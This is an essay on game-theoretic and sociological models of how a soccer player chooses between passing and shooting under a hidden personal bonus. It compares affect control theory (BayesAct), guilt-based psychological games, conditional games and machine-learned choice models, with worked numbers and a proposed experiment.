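Robinson and colleagues print the equation for how good an actor seems after an event. It has 29 terms, but the two main ones are 0.468 times the rating of his identity and 0.425 times the rating of his action. With only those two, a friend who abandons someone gets an impression of (0.468 × 2.8) − (0.425 × 2.3) = 0.33. The gap from 2.8 is 2.47, so this part of the deflection is 6.09. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

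| How the carrier sees himself | Deflection if he passes | Deflection if he shoots |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 0.77 | 6.09 |
| Scrooge | 3.18 | 0.04 |

A full calculation would add the other terms and the other eight gaps. For comparison, Robinson and colleagues report a total deflection of 2.0 for an employee correcting a boss and 19.0 for a nurse abandoning a patient.

Heise's theory does not account for a bonus. Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali (2013), in *Affect Control Processes*, extended the theory with an ordinary utility function, which can include one. Their version, BayesAct, also treats identities as uncertain, so an agent can learn who it is dealing with. Schröder, Hoey and Rogers (2016), in *Modeling Dynamic Identities and Uncertainty in Social Interactions*, the work that Radke and Orchard cite, presented BayesAct to sociologists and illustrated it with simulations.

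The simplest way to combine the two motives is to subtract a multiple of the deflection from the carrier's utility. If he values his own goals at 1.5 and the defender covers the pass 5/7 of the time, he gains 0.207 by shooting when the call is to pass. But if he sees himself as a friend, shooting adds 5.32 to the deflection, so he will pass if each unit of deflection bothers him as much as losing 0.04 of a teammate's goal. A carrier who sees himself as a scrooge will shoot even if he values his own goals no more than a teammate's, because passing here would be out of character.

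This could explain why people were more generous in the charity story than in the prize draw, since the two stories may have brought different identities to mind. It could also explain why a captain takes the last shot, if they see doing so as part of being a captain.

The difficulty is that the analyst chooses the words, and an analyst who chooses them after seeing the shot can explain almost anything. If the carrier thinks of his shot as rescuing the attack, "abandon" is the wrong rating. Robinson and colleagues make a similar point about the nurse, whose behaviour would seem much more fitting if the patient had wanted to be left alone and people described it as accommodating him.

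### Tests of the identity model

Hoey and colleagues cite experiments in which low deflection helped explain what leaders said in a simulated business, people's gestures in pairs, and who spoke next in small groups. These results support the original theory. Jung and Hoey tested BayesAct itself less directly, by comparing simulated players with earlier findings about people.

They placed 169 BayesAct agents on a network, where each played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. Each agent made one choice per round, which applied to all its neighbours. Jung and Hoey looked for five features of human play and concluded that the agents reproduced four:

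| Feature of human play | BayesAct agents |
|---|---|
| The shape of the network makes little difference | Yes |
| Cooperation falls over the first 20 rounds or so, then levels off | No, it hardly changes |
| Players who cooperate more earn less | Yes, in most versions |
| Players cooperate more if they did so last time, and if their neighbours did | Partly |
| Most players are mixed, with fewer at the extremes | Yes, in one version |

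The result for the fourth feature is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The feature has two parts, a response to neighbours and a tendency to repeat one's own last choice. The abstract gives a success rate of over two-thirds, but that figure is for the response to neighbours alone, in the version that showed it most often. That version almost never showed the tendency to repeat. No version showed both parts in more than 44% of the combinations of network and payoffs.

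Agents that used ratings from a survey of people who had played the game matched human behaviour less well than agents that used ratings of the dictionary words "flatter" and "abandon". The survey-based agents rarely repeated their last choice more often than expected by chance, and they never showed the human mix of player types. If the theory were right about why people cooperate, better measurements of their feelings should have improved the match.

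BayesAct agents consider low-deflection actions first and then pick the one with the best expected reward, so an agent with more time finds more ways to profit from acting out of character. In one set of simulated games, raising the time limit from zero to ten seconds cut cooperation from 69% to 49%. If people are similar, a defender can expect a hurried carrier to act in character and one with time to think to be more likely to chase his bonus.

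To use the model, the defender would need to know how the carrier sees himself and his teammate. BayesAct can learn identities from behaviour. In demonstrations on the University of Waterloo's project page, an agent playing a tutor recognised a student after two exchanges, and one playing a salesman recognised a robber after about eight. But those agents dealt directly with the person they were trying to identify, whereas a defender has to infer how two other people see each other. Jung and Hoey's agents could not represent this, because each merged its neighbours into a single average opponent.

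### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

A carrier may also pass because he does not want to let his teammate down. How guilty he would feel depends on what he thinks the teammate was expecting, which a list of who scored does not include. To represent such feelings, Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced *psychological games* in 1989, in which a player's utility depends on what everyone does and on what he believes, including what he believes others believe. In a *psychological equilibrium*, every player chooses a best response given his beliefs, and all the beliefs are correct.

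Suppose the carrier values his own goals at 1.5 and thinks there is a probability *t* in his teammate's mind that he will obey the call. If he shoots anyway, he feels guilt worth 0.3*t*. On hearing the call to pass, he compares

- passing, which is worth 0.414;
- shooting, which is worth 0.621 − 0.3*t*.

He passes if *t* is above 0.207/0.3, or about 0.69. As long as the defence stays the same, either expectation can therefore be self-fulfilling. If the teammate fully expects a pass, shooting is worth only 0.321, so the carrier passes. If the teammate expects a shot, the carrier feels no guilt about shooting, so he shoots.

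The carrier has the same bonus and the same capacity for guilt in both cases. With an ordinary utility function over goals, he would need two different bonuses. The model also predicts that trust may be hard to restore. After a few selfish shots, the teammate stops expecting the pass, and the carrier loses his reason to make it. He may keep shooting even if his bonus shrinks, as long as some of it remains.

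In a 1993 model by Matthew Rabin, players respond to intentions. They will give something up to help a person who they think is being kind to them, or to hurt one who they think is being unkind. Both motives matter less as the material stakes grow. A carrier might refuse to pass to a teammate who has been ignoring him, even though this hurts him and the team. If Rabin is right about stakes, the carrier should be less likely to do this in a final than in a friendly.

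The evidence for guilt of this kind is mixed. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Charness and Dufwenberg found that people who cooperated tended to believe that their partners expected it. But deciding to cooperate could also cause this belief, because people may assume that others expect what they have already decided to do. In *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2010), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues tried to rule this out by telling people what their partners had said they expected, and the correlation almost disappeared.

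Strangers in a laboratory may care less about disappointing each other than teammates do, so the result isn't conclusive for sport. It does show that a defender can't infer what a player's teammates expect from that player's loyalty, and would need separate evidence. The best evidence is probably the teammate's run, since a player who expects the pass will sprint early and one who has given up on it will jog.

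### Preferences that depend on other people's preferences

Guilt depends on what the teammate expects, but a carrier might also respond to what the teammate wants. In *conditional games*, which Wynn Stirling set out in a 2012 book, a player's ranking of the options can depend on what his teammate prefers. For example, the carrier can have one ranking if his teammate favours the pass and another if his teammate favours the shot.

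Stirling writes these preferences as weights that are never negative and add up to one. They follow the rules of probability, although they measure how much a player favours an option and not how likely it is. Suppose the teammate puts 0.7 on the pass and 0.3 on the shot. The carrier's weights depend on which of these the teammate favours:

| | Carrier's weight on passing | Carrier's weight on shooting |
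|---|---|---|
| **If the teammate favours the pass** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **If the teammate favours the shot** | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Multiplying the two players' weights ranks their possible combinations of preferences. Both favouring the pass gets 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and both favouring the shot gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The combination where only the carrier favours the pass gets 0.06, and the one where only the other player does gets 0.07. The carrier's overall weight on passing is therefore 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69.

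Now suppose the teammate has a sore leg and would rather not run, so the teammate's weights reverse. The carrier's weight on passing falls to (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.41, and he favours the shot. The carrier's own table has not changed, and he has no bonus. A defender who saw only the carrier's choices might conclude that he had become selfish, when he was shooting to spare his teammate the run.

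Hofmeyr and Ross (2019), in *Team Agency and Conditional Games*, argue that Stirling's framework generalises team reasoning. Bacharach's version assumes that the group already has a shared ranking of the possible combinations of actions. In a conditional game, that ranking comes from the players' individual preferences and their influence on one another. Players also need not ask themselves "what should we do?", because habit, training or custom can produce the same pattern. This matters for a carrier who has half a second to decide.

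Hofmeyr and Ross describe how Bacharach's theory of team reasoning allows for unreliable teammates. Bacharach supposed that each member reasons as part of the team with probability ω and otherwise falls back on some default action. The members who reason as a team choose the plan that is best on average, given these lapses. One of his examples is soccer's offside trap, in which the defenders run forward together to leave an attacker offside. If each of four defenders does his part 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four do so only 66% of the time.

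The same thing can happen in the attack without a code word. That attack scores 50% of the time if both players go for the pass, 35% if both go for the shot, and never if they choose differently. Suppose each player's default is the shot. If the plan is to pass, the attack scores with probability 0.5ω² + 0.35(1 − ω)², which exceeds 0.35 only if ω is above 14/17, or about 0.82. Below that, even a perfectly loyal team reasoner goes for the shot.

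Conditional games do seem to be mathematically more general, but that does not make them better at forecasting. A more general model can fit more behaviour, including behaviour that never occurs. The carrier's table has two rows because one teammate has two options. If the carrier responded separately to every combination of preferences among four teammates, the table would need 16 rows, and with ten teammates it would need 1,024. The multiplication also assumes that influence runs only from the teammate to the carrier. If each is waiting to find out what the other wants, the model has to be extended.

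Hofmeyr and Ross argue for the framework on conceptual grounds, not from its success in predicting choices. To forecast the carrier's choices with it, someone would have to measure his conditional preferences separately, perhaps by asking what he would do if he knew what each teammate wanted. His coach could ask him, but an opponent would have to look for matches in which a teammate's preferences had changed for a known reason, such as an injury.

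### Models fitted to thousands of choices

A more empirical approach is to collect many choices and use machine learning to find patterns in them. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues recorded 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in 2,416 games for *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024). Each game had two players, each choosing between two actions. Every participant played 20 games against changing, anonymous partners and learned the results only at the end.

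Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how often people chose each action, using only the eight payoffs. They then measured how close other models came to it on a scale of *completeness*, where random guessing scores 0% and the network scores 100%.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level-1 reasoning with logit errors and risk aversion, the same in every game | 82% |
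| Level-2 reasoning, with errors that vary from game to game | 96% |
| Errors and depth of reasoning that both vary from game to game | 97% |

In the last two models, a player still forms a belief about his opponent and usually picks the action with the higher expected utility. But for each game, a neural network sets the player's rationality parameter and a second parameter for how error-prone he thinks his opponent is. The improvement from 82% to 96% suggests that people's level of carelessness varies, and that the difficulty of the game affects how well they choose. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well added only one percentage point.

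This helps with the earlier problem of the careful carrier whose λ falls from 10 to 4.4 when a defender steps in front of his shot. An observer who assumes a constant λ would mistake him for a careless carrier with a bonus of 0.5. But if the observer has a model, trained on other players, that correctly predicts both values of λ, the carrier's shooting rates of 74% and 12% both imply a bonus of about 0.25, which is the true figure.

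Zhu and colleagues also built an index of complexity from features that a person can read off the payoffs, such as how many steps of reasoning the equilibrium requires and how much the payoffs vary. In a second experiment with 500 new games and about 1,000 new people, choices again followed the payoffs less closely in games that scored higher on the index. People also took longer over those games and felt less sure of their answers, but the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24.

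The index also includes unequal payoffs between the players, which may be a problem because the models assume that people care only about their own points. If someone gives up a few points to avoid an unfair result, the choice will look like a mistake, and a flexible model can fit it by treating unequal games as confusing. An analyst who applied the method to a selfish carrier could likewise mistake his private aim for carelessness.

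The data also excludes games like the pass-or-shoot game, whose equilibrium requires both players to randomize between actions, because Zhu and colleagues kept only games with an equilibrium in which each player picks one action. Their results concern strangers meeting for the first time and predict the share of people who choose an action, whereas a defender faces one person he may have studied for years.

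*A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Hyland, 2026) gives a theoretical account of variable behaviour. In its model of bounded rationality, a player weighs the utility of a choice against the mental effort of departing from his habits and prior beliefs. In the simplest case, this adds a constant to the log-odds of the logit rule. If a carrier with no bonus habitually shoots on 74% of attacks and λ = 5, he shoots 74% of the time against the defender who covers the pass 5/7 of the time, and 19% of the time against one who always covers the shot.

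An observer who leaves out habit will infer that λ is 3.9 and that the carrier has a bonus of 0.64. Varying how often the defender covers the pass will not expose the error, because the habit and this bonus predict exactly the same shooting rate against every defence. The defender can therefore mistake habit, like overconfidence and short-sightedness, for selfishness until the private reward changes.

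Hyland also models how someone can influence a choice by directing attention to one feature of it, without changing the chooser's values or beliefs. The model would cover a coach who says "we" need a goal instead of "you" need one, or a defender who reminds the carrier, just before the attack, that he is one goal short.

### Telling the models apart

The four kinds of model make different predictions when something other than the scoring chances or the carrier's bonus changes. The table shows one such change for each kind and the numbers the model requires.

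| Model | Numbers estimated from other people | Numbers needed for this carrier | A change that should affect his choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affect control theory (BayesAct) | About 260, plus ratings of words | Ratings of how he sees himself and his teammate, and the cost of deflection | The coach makes him captain |
| Psychological games | None | A weight on guilt, and a belief about each teammate | He learns that his teammate no longer expects a pass |
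| Conditional games | None | Two per teammate's option in the simplest case, and many more in a full team | He learns that his teammate would rather he shot |
| Context-dependent errors | About 370,000 | His bonus | The situation becomes harder to read |

The figure of 370,000 is for the version with 96% completeness, which uses two neural networks with about 184,000 parameters each. Zhu and colleagues tested the model on games that were not used in training. The parameters are set during training, so an analyst can't adjust them afterwards to explain a particular carrier's shot. The guilt model has far fewer parameters, but an analyst who can choose the carrier's beliefs after the match can make it fit whatever he did.

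Context-dependent models have the best record of predicting new behaviour. Affect control theory can also predict it, but only if the analyst fixes the labels in advance, as researchers already do with the ratings. Psychological games can predict it if researchers measure players' beliefs separately. Conditional games have the weakest record so far. Unless researchers measure the conditional preferences separately, these models only redescribe what a player did.

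All four models use utilities. Heise's original theory came closest to doing without them, but BayesAct put a utility function back in. The four models support a limited form of Radke and Orchard's doubt, which is that a forecast may need to include identities, expectations or difficulty as well as a player's payoffs.

None of these models appears to have been tested on an opponent who is part of a team. Jung and Hoey's agents had neighbours but no teammates, and Zhu and colleagues' participants played alone. The BayesAct papers that the University of Waterloo lists up to 2021 include studies of groups working together online, but none of a group facing an adversary. A laboratory version of the pass-or-shoot game could provide such a test. Two people would play as attackers with a secret call, and one of them would have a hidden bonus. A third player would earn money for predicting when the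 attacker with the bonus disobeys the call. The experimenter could then make the changes in the table one at a time and see which model's forecasts would have helped the third player most.
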